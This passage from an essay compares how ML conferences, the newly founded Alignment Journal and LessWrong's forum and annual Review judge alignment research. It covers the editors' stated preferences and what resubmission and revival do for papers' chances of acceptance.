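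This is a small and favourable sample. The organisers chose the examples, and all three papers had been accepted, so we can't tell how often the reviewers found or missed a serious error. No one seems to have compared the reviewers' findings with forum comments on similar work.

The same group then founded *The Alignment Journal*, which opened for submissions in October 2026, according to its own announcement (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It pays its reviewers and promises to publish a review summary with every paper. Researchers can volunteer to review a particular paper, and editors decide whether they are qualified. Taking volunteers should attract people who care about the subject, as a forum does. The founders planned to let reviewers know who wrote each paper, because they thought preprints and AI tools had made anonymity hopeless. This avoids some pretence, but an author's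 reputation could then influence reviewers, as it did the voters on "Affordance Widths".

### What reviewers prefer

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the journal's founders, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), say they think machine-learning conferences are badly suited to some alignment research. They want to publish careful theoretical work that lacks the "right shape" for a conference, for example because it doesn't improve a model's score on a well-known benchmark. They also say that some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers. Similarly, one Alignment Forum user said that alignment researchers avoid peer review because it is slow and few reviewers are experts in alignment.

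These impressions come from people who are promoting a journal or making a complaint, and none of them names a sound paper that conferences repeatedly rejected because of its form. *Proceedings of ILIAD* also acknowledges that conferences now publish far more alignment and safety work than they used to. Most of that work is empirical, and the organisers think this is partly for a good reason, which is that researchers now have capable models to test their ideas on.

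It would be hard to prove from rejections alone that reviewers share a taste. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance. Three independent committees would all reject such a paper only 1.8% of the time, but NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, including about 2,150 in that range. If their authors kept resubmitting them, nearly 40 would be rejected three times by chance alone. Acceptance rates by topic wouldn't be conclusive either, because authors who expect a hostile reception may never submit.

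The Alignment Journal's editors have written down their preferences, which are the best documented in this area. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a paper's main claim should still matter if you remove any particular model, dataset or benchmark from it. The editors reject most benchmark papers without review. They also reject without review evaluations of AI systems that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and surveys without deep synthesis. A second set of editors following the same rules would reject nearly all of the same papers.

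A specialised journal has to leave things out, and this one tells authors in advance, so I wouldn't call its exclusions errors. But if every venue had the same rules, some useful work would be rejected everywhere. The journal's preferences are roughly the reverse of those its founders attribute to conferences. If the founders are right, the journal will accept some good work that conferences would refuse, and conferences will accept some that the journal would refuse.

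### A second chance

A rejected conference paper can go to another conference, where a new committee will judge it. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper between the top 10% and the top 25% has a 51% chance of acceptance. With three independent attempts, its chance rises to

1 − 0.49³ ≈ 88%

Suppose that a paper of the same quality is on a subject that reviewers everywhere dislike, which cuts its chance of acceptance to 5% per attempt. Its chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts is then only 14%. Although new committees are a good remedy for bad luck, they therefore do little to correct a shared prejudice, especially as machine-learning conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the same community.

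Resubmission helps weak papers too. A paper from the bottom half also has about a 5% chance per attempt, and so the same 14% chance after three. These figures are somewhat too high because papers in each group differ in quality, but authors can also use the reviews to improve a paper before they resubmit it. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had been published somewhere by 2021.

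A forum post usually gets one spell on the front page. A link from a popular post or a moderator's decision to curate it can bring it back, but this happens to few posts. LessWrong's moderators curate about 3% of posts, and users nominated only 14% of the posts from 2024 for the Review. Many of the rest didn't need a second look, but some may have been good posts that too few people had read to nominate.

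Kokotajlo's post on computing power shows that a revival can work. When he suggested it to Shimi, he said it had received less feedback than he expected. It later attracted an unusually large share of the reviews in the LessWrong Review of 2021's posts. But he was already well known, and an obscure author would have had a harder time.

The Review can correct a post's bad luck and gives a fad time to fade, but its voters come from the same community as the people who gave the karma, so a post needs readers from elsewhere to escape their shared taste. Crossposting provides some, as the large differences between LessWrong and the EA Forum on animal welfare suggest, and so does turning the post into a conference paper. The Alignment Journal also considers substantially extended conference papers, so three quite different groups could eventually judge the same research.

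Most of these second chances are for work that did badly the first time. A paper that one committee wrongly accepts doesn't normally go to another. *Proceedings of ILIAD* suggests that a future journal could review published papers again if problems emerged or a paper proved more important than expected. The LessWrong Review already does something like this for popular posts, but only if enough people nominate them.
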